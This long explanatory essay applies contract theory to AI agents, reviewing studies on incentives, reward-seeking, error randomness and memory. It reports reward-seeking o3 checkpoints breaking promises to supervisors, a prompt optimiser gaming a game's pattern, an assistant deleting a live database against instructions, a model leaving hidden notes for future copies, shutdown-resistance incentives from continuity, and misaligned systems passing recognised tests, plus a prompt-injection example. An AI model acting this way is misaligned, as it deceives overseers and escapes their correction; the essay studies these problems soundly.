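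Even a model that fully adopted its principal's aims would have to work out what the principal wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) examined how models estimate what a person would pay for things. If someone would pay 30 for one item and 20 for another, they should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus a payment of 10. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could summarise them accurately.

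### Does a preferred outcome make a model work harder?

A stable ranking would be useful in a contract only if the agent worked to get the outcomes it ranked highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues, using outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given religion or nationality. The models' rankings were coherent, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them.

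They then gave each model a writing task, such as an essay, a grant abstract or a translation, and described it as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without knowing which version each came from.

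Across 8,400 comparisons, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models could do better work, though, since a passage urging them to do well won 76.8% of comparisons and had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised the win rate to 61.2%.

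Disbelief in the sponsor is at best part of the reason the models did not work harder. A person would not work harder for an imaginary bonus either, but the models' work got worse when an equally imaginary sponsor was going to fund something harmful. That work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work written with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers were likely to have trained models to avoid, so the drop in quality may be a milder form of refusal.

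### Bonus talk and bigger budgets

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Jipu Su, November 2026) reports a smaller experiment that compared promises with real resources. It used 60 tasks with answers that a program could check, 15 each in calendar scheduling, combining data from tables, answering questions from documents, and planning. Su ran every task under four conditions (240 runs). The prompt was either neutral or included a message that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success, and the resources were either fixed or varied with the value of the task.

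With fixed resources, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had one attempt and up to 1,200 tokens for thinking. It succeeded on 90% of tasks with the neutral prompt and 86.7% with the message about a bonus, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). This is weak evidence that such messages never work, because the model was already close to perfect on three of the four kinds of task, and only the 15 scheduling tasks left much room for improvement.

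In the other arrangement, Su gave the more valuable tasks, including all the scheduling tasks, to Kimi K3.1 Pro with a budget of 3,000 thinking tokens. A program checked every answer, and the agent could try again after a failure with feedback on the error. With the neutral prompt, success rose from 0.60 to 1.00 on the scheduling tasks and by 10 percentage points over all 60 tasks (p = 0.032). With the bonus message, success over all 60 tasks rose by about 13 percentage points (p = 0.008).

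The expensive arrangement cost 4.8 times as much as the cheap one, assuming that the larger model's tokens were four times as expensive. Even if it always succeeded, it would deliver more successes per dollar only if the cheap arrangement succeeded less than about 21% of the time (1/4.8). The cheap arrangement did much better than that even on the scheduling tasks, so a buyer would choose the expensive one only when a failure was especially costly.

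The improvement is evidence of added capability, not motivation. A stronger model did most of the work, thought for longer and got a second attempt. This is like replacing the firm in the house search with a better one and letting it search twice. Su defines an incentive as something that depends on verified results, but in this experiment the model and its budget depended on the value of the task. Only the second attempt depended on results, and it went to agents that had failed. A test of motivation would keep the model and its budget the same and vary only whether success earned it more resources later.

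In a separate simulation in the paper, the full incentive scheme more than doubled the return on spending, from 7.09 to 16.67. But Su programmed the simulated agent to choose its effort by weighing payments against costs, so the simulation assumed that the agent would respond to incentives. Even then, raising the bonus rate by half increased the return by only 1.7%, a change too small to distinguish from zero, while cutting the agent's permissions to a low level reduced the return by 74.6%. The simulation also supports a theorem about agents that keep their identity over time, which is relevant to the question of memory.

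Su found, as did Zhou and Ackerman, that promised outcomes had no detectable effect. They measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether wording matters at all. A model urged to do better can nearly always make an essay longer or more detailed, but urging does not give it a better method for a scheduling problem, where the answer is right or wrong. Zhou and Ackerman's successful prompt also seems likely to have worked as an instruction, by making clear that the user wanted unusually good writing.

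### Is there a cost that the model would like to avoid?

Neither of those experiments made the agent bear a cost. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, designed a game that does. It is based on Holmström's theory of teams, in which each member bears the full cost of its own effort but gets only part of the benefit. Each agent must choose between several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which, and to do so it must pay a fee and give up the chance to earn a reward on its own task. It can then post an anonymous warning.

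In the cleanest version, a script plays the other agents, so that paying for the information guarantees the team's success and not paying guarantees its failure. The team's success is worth 1 in total, and the model receives a share α of it. The forgone reward is worth 0.35, and the fee is k. The model gains from paying if

α − 0.35 − k > 0

With a fee of 0.10, finding the information costs 0.45 and creates a benefit of 1, so the team always gains from it, but the model gains only if its share is above 45%. Malenfant varied the share and tried nine different fees, giving 3,015 decisions per model.

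Three of the five models in this test began paying for the information more than half the time at close to the predicted share. The share at which they did so differed from the prediction by an average of 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model paid when paying would lose it 0.05, make no difference, or gain it 0.05.

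| Model | Loses 0.05 | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |

The other two models did not behave this way. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 paid 23.1 percentage points more often when its share was high, but it paid more than half the time at every setting. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying would lose it points. It correctly answered every question about which choice earned more points, so it had not misunderstood the payoffs. In some written explanations, models said they accepted the loss to protect the other agent from the unsafe option.

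Claude Opus 4.8 is harder to classify. It paid in 46.3% of all decisions where paying would lose it points, but in only 14.8% of those where the loss was 0.05. So it must have paid more often when the loss was larger, which is the opposite of what a self-interested agent would do. A close match at the switching point does not mean that a model follows its own interests elsewhere.

The results also changed when models played the whole game with each other. As the fee rose from 0.15 to 0.40, GPT-5.6 Sol's payment rate fell from 98.9% to 4.4%, and it mostly earned the private reward instead. Claude Fable 5, which had almost always paid in the scripted version, paid 55.6% of the time when the fee was zero and never when it was 0.40. Muse Spark 1.1 also paid less often as the fee rose, but most of its moves became invalid, so paying less often was not always a deliberate choice to save the fee.

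These results are the best evidence so far that a model's choices can follow a contract. They are weaker evidence on whether models dislike effort, because the fee was a number in a payoff rule and the model's task was to act on that rule. Sol may have avoided the fee for the same reason that it would avoid a wrong answer in an arithmetic test. To find the hidden cost that the theory assumes, an experiment would have to show a model avoiding work that nobody had told it to count as a cost.

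Pressure to avoid paying for information can also come from outside the model. Malenfant used GEPA, an automated method that rewrites a model's prompt to raise its score, on Muse Spark 1.1. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which it paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompt exploited a pattern in the game: the option that looked most valuable was always the unsafe one. Removing the pattern reduced the success rate to 12.5%, and reversing it reduced the rate to zero. The result resembles shirking, but it came from a search for high-scoring prompts and did not require the model to find the work unpleasant.

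### Do models pursue reward itself?

If training on rewards taught a model to seek reward, the developer could use reward as an incentive. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3. They tested versions from four stages of one training run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so their results do not describe the released o3.

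A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to help its users whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separated the two motives by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. If the first copy uses its grader's preferred style 80% of the time and the second uses that same style 30% of the time, the 50-point gap measures how far the model sides with the grader over users.

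They repeated this for three harmless features of code, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, and also replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late stages of training. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

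A more serious test of honesty required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish its task. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When it believed the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. The corresponding figures for the early version were 40% and 24%. The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the belief that honesty earned reward accounted for most of the gap between its two rates.

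In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, but on three of four tests it found that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They think this training had not fully overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. A version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original, but a similar version of Kimi K2.5 had a gap of only 15, compared with 2 for the original.

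The trend in o3 was clear on short programming problems and on the broken-promise test, but mixed on two of the other main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues could not explain why. They also could not rule out that some feature of the invented documents made the grader more persuasive than the other parties.

Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that a model can treat reward somewhat as an employee treats pay. The late version changed its behavior according to what it believed would earn reward, even against the wishes of the people in charge. The study does not establish whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. An employer can often ignore that question, because wages motivate the employee either way. It matters more for a model that might at some point have no grader, since a model that sought approval only to avoid retraining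 would then have no reason to keep behaving well.

A developer would still find it hard to base a contract on this tendency. Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs through training because a model may distrust a claim about the grader in a prompt or treat it as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised a stated conflict between grader and user as a test, so it chose the user's style. This may partly explain why the promises in Su's prompts and in Zhou and Ackerman's had no effect, though those studies used different models and rewards. A developer who has to retrain a model to make it believe in a bonus could instead use that training to change its behaviour directly.

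## What changes when the agent's behaviour is partly random?

Contract theory can handle an agent that behaves partly at random, as long as the odds of each action are stable and respond to the contract. Randomness makes incentives more expensive. But a principal can run the same model on the same task many times to measure those odds, which no employer can do with a person. Rerunning the model does not correct errors that every copy makes, and it is a slow way to find rare harmful acts.

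### Four kinds of randomness

In the standard hidden-action model, the result already depends partly on luck as well as on the agent's action. In the house search described earlier, a firm that searches seriously still fails two times in ten.

In game theory, a player may also randomise deliberately so that an opponent cannot exploit its habits. Suppose the buyer offers a flat fee of 20, can spend 4 to check whether the firm searched, and withholds the fee if it did not. The firm would always idle if the buyer never checked, and would always search if the buyer always checked, which would make the checks a waste of money. In equilibrium, the buyer checks half the time, so the firm expects 10 whether it searches or idles. The firm idles one time in five, so a check saves the buyer 4 on average, exactly what it costs. If a check cost only 2, the firm would idle one time in ten.

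A language model might also idle one time in five, but only because the software draws each token at random, so cheaper checks would not change how often it idles. Turning off the random draw does not make behaviour fully repeatable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task. They set temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero where the model allowed it. Results still varied between runs, and the likely causes include rounding in the arithmetic and server load. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small early differences led to different solutions.

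Models are also sensitive to small changes of wording. A person would treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request, but an AI agent may handle one and fail on the other. Rabanser and colleagues tried five paraphrases of each task and found that this sensitivity differed a lot between models, although most handled simulated technical faults well. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates sampling from wording by holding the input fixed and measuring only the variation between identical calls. Rerunning one prompt averages out the variation from sampling but repeats any effect of the wording.

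### Which signals belong in a contract?

*Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) examines when a principal who already sees the result should also base pay on other, imperfect information. Economists call the answer the informativeness principle: pay should depend on any signal that gives information about the agent's action beyond what the result reveals. *Pay for Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), a Nobel lecture, adds that a contract should leave out signals that give no such information.

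Each combination of result and signal has a probability if the agent worked and a probability if the agent idled. If the ratio of the first to the second changes with the signal while the result stays the same, the signal belongs in the contract.

Suppose the buyer can see whether the firm logged ten viewings. A firm that searches seriously logs all ten 90% of the time and an idle firm 30% of the time, whether or not it finds a house. The probability of a success with a full log is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if the firm searched and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 if it idled, a ratio of 6. For a success without a full log, the ratio is only 0.29, so it is evidence of idleness. If the buyer pays only for a success with a full log, the bonus b must satisfy 0.72b − 10 ≥ 0.12b, so it must be at least about 16.7. At that minimum, expected pay falls from 20 to 12, and the firm's rent from 10 to 2.

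If the buyer pays only for successes on sunny days, which make up half of all days, the bonus has to double to 50, and expected pay stays at 20. The extra condition adds only risk, which is a drawback if the firm dislikes it.

A signal can be useful even if the agent cannot influence it. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of oil companies, which nearly all benefit when the oil price rises. Comparing one company with its rivals filters out some of that luck, though many chief executives' bonuses are not based on such a comparison. Holmström's 1979 model assumes an agent who dislikes risk, so better information helps by reducing the extra pay that compensates for risk, whereas in the house search it helps by reducing the rent. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, point out that the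 original condition relies on a mathematical shortcut that checks only whether the agent would gain from a small change in effort.

The principle concerns the agent's choice, but when actions are sampled, that choice only changes how likely each action is. Suppose an AI agent searches seriously 60% of the time, and can raise this to 90% by first rereading its instructions, at a cost of 3 to itself. A serious search still succeeds 80% of the time and an idle one 40%, so rereading raises the chance of success from 64% to 76%. A buyer who sees only the result must offer a bonus of 3/0.12 = 25 for success to make rereading worthwhile, and expects to pay 19. A buyer who sees whether the agent searched seriously can instead offer 3/0.3 = 10 for a serious search, and expects to pay 9.

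Unlike the firm in the original example, the agent keeps a rent of 6 even though the buyer can fully observe its action, because the action is only a noisy sign of what the agent chose. The buyer would have to observe the rereading itself to pay just 3. Pay should then no longer depend on the result, which would add only luck.

If the agent has no such choice and searches 60% of the time whatever the contract offers, no signal can be informative in Holmström's sense, and a bonus is wasted. The same signals can still help a developer decide how to train the model or a customer decide whether to use it.

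### Consistent and inconsistent failure

Two models can have the same error rate and need different remedies. Suppose each answers yes-or-no questions, one for each of 100 tasks. Model A always fails on the same 20 tasks. Model B fails at random 20% of the time on every task. The principal can run a model several times and take the majority answer. With three independent runs, B's majority is wrong if two or three of the runs are wrong:

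3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The table adds a Model C, which fails 60% of the time on every task.

| Model | Error with one run | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always fails on the same 20 tasks | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B: fails 20% of the time on every task | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| C: fails 60% of the time on every task | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Voting does not help A, and it makes C worse because C's most common answer is wrong. For B, going from one run to three prevents 9.6 errors per 100 questions, which is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 21 runs. Going from three to five is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 43 runs.

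A bonus for success changes B's error rate only if it changes some choice B makes. If B could halve its error rate by checking its answers, at a cost of 1, a bonus of 10 would be enough to make checking worthwhile. If B has no such choice, the principal can buy more runs or retrain the model, but a bonus won't help. A's errors are no easier to interpret. A might be choosing wrong answers that suit some aim of its own, in which case a contract could perhaps change its choices, or it might not know how to do those 20 tasks.

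Rabanser and colleagues note that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a model like A from one like B. They score a model's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on that task, and average over tasks. A scores 1 and B scores 0.36.

### Do models fail more like A or more like B?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They split a model's error into two parts:

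error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error due to variance. If success scores 1 and failure 0, B averages 0.8 on every task. Its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so variance accounts for 80% of B's error and none of A's.

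In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family of up to 32 billion parameters. Developers have since replaced all of these with stronger models. The tasks included two sets of multiple-choice questions (GPQA, on graduate-level science, and MMLU, on general knowledge), real software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance on those tests comes from both random sampling and sensitivity to the prompt.

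The clearest pattern was that, on every kind of task, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. They split the answers at the median length and found that variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced this share for every model except Sonnet 4.

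Model size had no consistent effect on the share of error that came from variance. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As models grew, variance's share of the error fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they could reliably follow a long path to it.

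Critics on the forum LessWrong accepted much of the data but disputed what it implied. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM objected that the share of error due to variance does not measure the size of the error. A capable system with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent, while a broken one that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The yes-or-no example supports this objection, because the share of B's error due to variance equals its success rate. If B improved from 80% to 95%, it would make a quarter as many errors but become "more incoherent". This effect cannot easily explain the finding about length, however, because models were less accurate on the questions that needed more reasoning.

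RobertM also argued that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, and that results from small models could not support predictions about superintelligence. A reply from the paper's side conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure. A further reply called the finding about length extremely robust and the relationship with size complex. It also argued that a system scheming against its developers would appear in the data as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. That is true of a system that schemes in every run, but one that waits for a rare opportunity would look harmless in a sample of 30.

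*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the result on length. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. If so, the extra scatter might come from the questions and reveal little about the models. Comparing long and short answers to the same question does not rule this out. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found no general link between the length of reasoning and the consistency of a model's probability judgments, but it compared different judgments with one another, not repeated answers to one question.

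The causes of inconsistent errors also matter to a principal, because the remedies differ. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes between a model that loses track of an early instruction, one that fails to look for information it needs, and one that understands the situation and still chooses badly. To tell these apart, it proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision, or giving the model an explicit way to ask for information, and seeing which failures disappear. Its author expected that losing track of instructions would explain most of the inconsistency, but had not run the test.

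Newer models show both patterns. *ScienceIDE* (2026) gave agents difficult tasks based on scientific software, and in 28% of model-task combinations, the first three attempts included both a success and a failure. Gemini's outcome changed on 33 of 85 tasks, Kimi's on 29 and Astra's on only eight. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes an expense-claim task on which Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs, while Qwen scored 0.80 once but did not repeat it. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

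### What a principal gains from reruns

An employer sees each piece of work once. If a house-search firm fails, the buyer cannot have it search the same market again with no memory of the first attempt. A principal who uses a language model can often rerun a test task this way to see what happens.

Repeated runs remove much of the luck from the hidden-action problem. After one failure, the buyer in the original example can't tell whether the firm idled. Over 100 independent runs, a model that searches seriously should succeed about 80 times and an idle one about 40. The typical sampling error is only four or five successes, so the principal would be extremely unlikely to confuse the two. The principal can also directly measure how a model's behaviour responds to a change of contract by running it under two contracts with everything else unchanged, as Malenfant's experiments on paying for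 information did.

Reruns can also show that a success was misleading. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times on each of 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of tasks changed score band (pass, partial or fail) between runs. They also separated the variation in scores between tasks from the variation between runs of the same task. All of A's variation would be between tasks, and all of B's would be between runs. A customer who knew this could avoid giving A the tasks it always fails, but would gain nothing by choosing which tasks to give B.

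### What reruns cannot do

Voting works well only if the runs fail independently, but copies of a model share the same training, so they may make the same mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models that process images to follow a tangled path and list its eight colours in order. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, because there are so many possible sequences.

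Voting helps less when runs share even some of their errors. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time on a set of 100 tasks, but half of its errors come from ten tasks that it always fails and the other half fall at random on the remaining 90. A majority of three runs then has an error rate of 13.1% instead of 10.4%, and no number of runs can bring it below 10%. Using models from different companies may help less than hoped, because Hägele and colleagues cite research in which larger models' errors were more correlated, even across companies. Hadfield and Koh similarly argue that AI shoppers' mistakes need not distort prices in a large market if they are independent and average out to zero, but that a bias shared by many shoppers can distort them.

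Rare acts are hard to find by repeated testing. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, a principal needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A test of 1,000 runs would miss it about nine times in ten. A company that used the model a million times a day should expect about 100 harmful acts daily. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. A contract that pays for average performance has the same weakness.

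In one experiment by Hägele and colleagues, averaging several answers to a GPQA question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. They call the method impractical for actions in the world, where the starting point usually cannot be restored. For example, Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that deletion could not have been averaged with other attempts.

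A principal can instead ask several copies what to do next and carry out only the majority's choice. On a long task, the copies need to vote at every important step, because otherwise they soon end up in different situations and their proposals no longer answer the same question. *SaaS-Bench* found the largest differences between runs on complex tasks that involved several applications, where an early divergence had more chances to grow.

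### Is a random agent still an agent?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents built on language models are not "normal agents". To say that something has goals or makes plans, an observer must be able to pick it out from its surroundings and recognise it again later. People have bodies and companies have legal identities, but a language-model agent is known mostly by its output. If the same prompt can produce contradictory answers, it is hard to tell which traits belong to a lasting agent and which came from one random draw. If a slight rewording can change its apparent goals, two prompts meant for the same agent may in effect address different agents. They also object that models keep no record of past exchanges, a memory problem separate from randomness. They do not oppose using these systems, but want developers to measure how stable an agent's identity and behaviour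 are before, during and after use.

In contract theory, a principal choosing a contract needs to know how likely each result is under each contract on offer. A stable set of probabilities provides this, whether or not those probabilities belong to a lasting self.

The house search shows how the calculation would change. Suppose the agent does not switch sharply from idling to searching at a bonus of 25, but searches with a probability that rises smoothly with the bonus b:

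P(search) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(0.4b − 10)/2))

The term 0.4b − 10 is what the agent gains by searching instead of idling. At a bonus of 25 it gains nothing, so it searches half the time, and the buyer keeps 45 on average. The best bonus is now about 33, at which the agent searches 83% of the time and the buyer keeps about 49. An agent that always chose the better option would have left the buyer with 60. The theory still gives a best bonus, but randomness makes that bonus larger and the buyer's profit smaller. Economists already study behaviour like this as stochastic choice, and Hadfield and Koh point to work on what it implies for demand.

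This reply works better for sampling than for sensitivity to wording. A principal can estimate the odds for one prompt by running it many times, and can include ordinary paraphrases in the test. But a working agent also reads text from other people, and some of them choose their words to cause trouble. In the earlier purchasing example, the vendor needed only one instruction on a catalogue page to divert forty orders. Stable odds across ordinary wordings offer little protection against someone who can keep trying until one wording works.

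## What changes when the principal controls the agent's memory?

A principal that controls an AI agent's memory can use it in two ways that an employer cannot. It can carry the agent's record from one job to the next, which may give the agent a reason to behave well. Or it can withhold the record so that the agent cannot tell whether a task is real or a test. The theory behind the second use is more developed, but it is most useful when tests are hard to recognise, and recent models often recognise them.

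### Memory in dealings between people

In the house search described earlier, the buyer hires the firm once. Suppose instead that the buyer is an investor who needs a house every month and can hire the same firm again. Shirking now gains the firm 2 this month but ends the relationship, while cooperation is worth 1 in every later month. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff next month is worth today. The later months are together worth

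δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

The firm cooperates if this is at least 2, so δ must be at least 2/3. The factor δ reflects both the firm's patience and the chance that there will be a next month. Even a perfectly patient firm would be right at the threshold if the relationship had a one-in-three chance of ending each month for an unrelated reason. An agent with no stake in later months has a δ of 0 and takes the 2.

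Reputation can replace part of a bonus. In the original example, a serious search costs 10 and succeeds 80% of the time, while an idle one succeeds 40% of the time. The investor now pays a bonus b for each suitable house and replaces the firm after its first failure. Success therefore brings the firm both the bonus and another month's work, which together must be worth 25, the amount the bonus alone had to be before. At the lowest bonus that motivates a serious search, having the job is worth 10 to the firm, so the bonus has to be 25 − 10δ. If δ is 0.9, a bonus of 16 is enough, and expected pay falls from 20 to 12.80 a month. But the investor must be willing to replace firms that searched seriously and were unlucky.

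William Rogerson showed in 1985 that the best long-run contract for a risk-averse agent makes later pay depend on earlier results, even if the work in one period is unrelated to the work in the next. This is because spreading a reward over time makes it cheaper. Suppose an employee's satisfaction with a month's pay is the square root of the amount. She normally earns 36 a month, for a satisfaction of 6, and a success this month must raise her total satisfaction by 4. Paying the whole reward now takes 100 this month and 36 next month, or 136 in total. Paying 64 in both months gives her the same total satisfaction for 128. The employer gains from spreading the reward only if the employee can't save part of a bonus, because otherwise she would spread it herself.

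A language model has no income to spread over time, so Rogerson's reason for using memory has no obvious counterpart. Reputation is more promising because it only requires the agent to care about what happens after the current task.

### What a language model carries forward

A language model sees only its context, so it will not recall commitments or preferences from an earlier exchange unless the software adds them back. Perrier and Bennett distinguish continuity, where an agent stays the same within a session, from persistence, where it stays the same across sessions. Feeding the earlier conversation back in helps with both, but only up to a point, because a model may give less weight to any one part of its context as the context grows.

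Developers increasingly sell agents with memory. Jipu Su's *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, the source of the bonus-message experiment described earlier, lists several, including Meta's Muse and OpenClaw, which runs and keeps its records on the user's machine. Whoever runs such an agent can usually delete or rewrite parts of its memory, or add records of events that never happened.

When the operator controls an AI agent's memory, reputation becomes one-sided. In ordinary repeated dealings, both sides remember whether promises were kept, so an employer who withholds a promised bonus will find the next promise less effective. An AI agent cannot learn from a broken promise if its operator has deleted the record of it, and it cannot easily check a note claiming that the operator has always paid. The operator therefore has less to lose by cheating, and an agent that understood this would have less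 reason to believe the operator's promises. An independent record that the operator could not alter would help with both problems.

### Continuity as something to design

Su proves a theorem about how much an agent has to care about the future before it will work hard. Let H be the agent's payoff in one period from high effort and L its payoff from low effort. If H is lower than L, the agent works hard only if

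δ ≥ (L − H)/L

If H is at least as high as L, the agent needs no stake in the future. In the monthly house search, a bonus of 20 makes H equal to 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 and L equal to 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the threshold is 0.25. If the buyer can verify only 90% of successes and pays only for those, H falls to 4.4 and L to 7.2, and the threshold rises to about 0.39. Su concludes that a principal can make up for weak checks with a longer relationship.

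The formula resembles older results about repeated games, but Su's treatment of δ as a software setting instead of a fact about the agent is new. Su proposes a ledger that records how long an agent has served, how much memory it has kept and whether anyone has reset it. The software combines these into a continuity score between 0 and 1, which drops to 0 after a reset. It also holds back part of the agent's computing allocation and releases it only if the agent stays for a minimum number of reviews.

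An agent probably needs more continuity than the theorem implies. The theorem's formula fits a principal who always catches low effort and never punishes high effort. But Su's principal sees only results and ends the arrangement after a verified failure, so it will sometimes dismiss an agent that worked hard and keep one that did not. Under that rule, the earlier calculation applies, and a bonus of 20 is enough only if 25 − 10δ is 20 or less. This means δ must be at least 0.5, twice the threshold the formula gives.

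Su also writes that a stateless agent cannot sustain high effort, however large the bonus, if effort is costly or verification is imperfect. This does not follow from the theorem, since a verified bonus of 25 lowers the threshold to 0. The claim would be true if the bonus arrived only after the session ended, because an agent with no stake in later sessions would have no use for it then.

Su's simulation offers little support for continuity as an incentive. Simulated effort lasted under the full scheme and faded almost to nothing under simpler ones, which Su takes as agreement with the theorem. But removing the tenure component from the full scheme changed the return on spending by only 0.1%, so other parts of the scheme must have sustained the effort. Su attributes this to the simulated bonuses, which were already large enough to motivate effort without any concern for the future. The experiment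 with real models did not vary continuity.

Su acknowledges that continuity also creates a danger, because an agent that values its future has a reason to resist shutdown, as in the earlier example of a system that gained more by disabling its off switch than by working. Su's safeguards include giving new agents little authority and making resets easy. But if easy resets mean an operator may wipe the agent at any time for reasons unrelated to its work, good behaviour does less to protect the agent's future, and δ falls.

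### Does the agent have to remember?

An agent can care about the future without remembering the past. In the monthly house search, the investor has to remember whether the firm failed, but the firm only has to know the rule and want next month's job, even if it has forgotten every earlier search. Conversely, an agent with a perfect record of its past sessions might not care whether it has another.

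A language model could have a stake in the future if training gave it a lasting goal, such as the success of a certain company. Every copy would start with that goal, even with no memory of earlier copies, and each might give up something now to help later ones. So a model that forgets everything after a session does not necessarily have a discount factor of 0.

Hadfield and Koh cite a safety test in which a Claude model expected its memory to disappear and tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. The test shows that an operator may not fully control the memory of an agent that can write files, but a single test does not show how common the behaviour is or that it came from a lasting goal. Hadfield and Koh call games with imperfect memory important and understudied, partly because even defining an equilibrium in them is hard.

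### Hiding whether a task is real

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies an agent that cares about the future but doesn't know which stage of the game it is in. A principal wants to use an AI system for a task in which it can act well or badly. The system is either aligned or misaligned, and the principal knows only the probability π that it is misaligned. The payoffs are as follows.

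| What happens | Principal | Aligned type | Misaligned type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal deploys the system, and it acts well | G | G | −1 |
| Principal deploys the system, and it acts badly | −1 | −1 | R |
| Principal does not deploy the system | 0 | 0 | 0 |

G and R are both positive, and R measures how much the misaligned type gains by acting badly. Chen and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that the misaligned type would rather stay unused than act well. If it preferred acting well to staying unused, the principal could get good behaviour every time, much as an employer can with someone who needs the job. The principal cannot pay or punish the system, or restrict its actions, but it can run N tests and use the results to decide whether to deploy it.

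If the system recognises tests, they can't distinguish an aligned type from a misaligned one, because both will pass every test. The misaligned type will then act badly as soon as it is in use.

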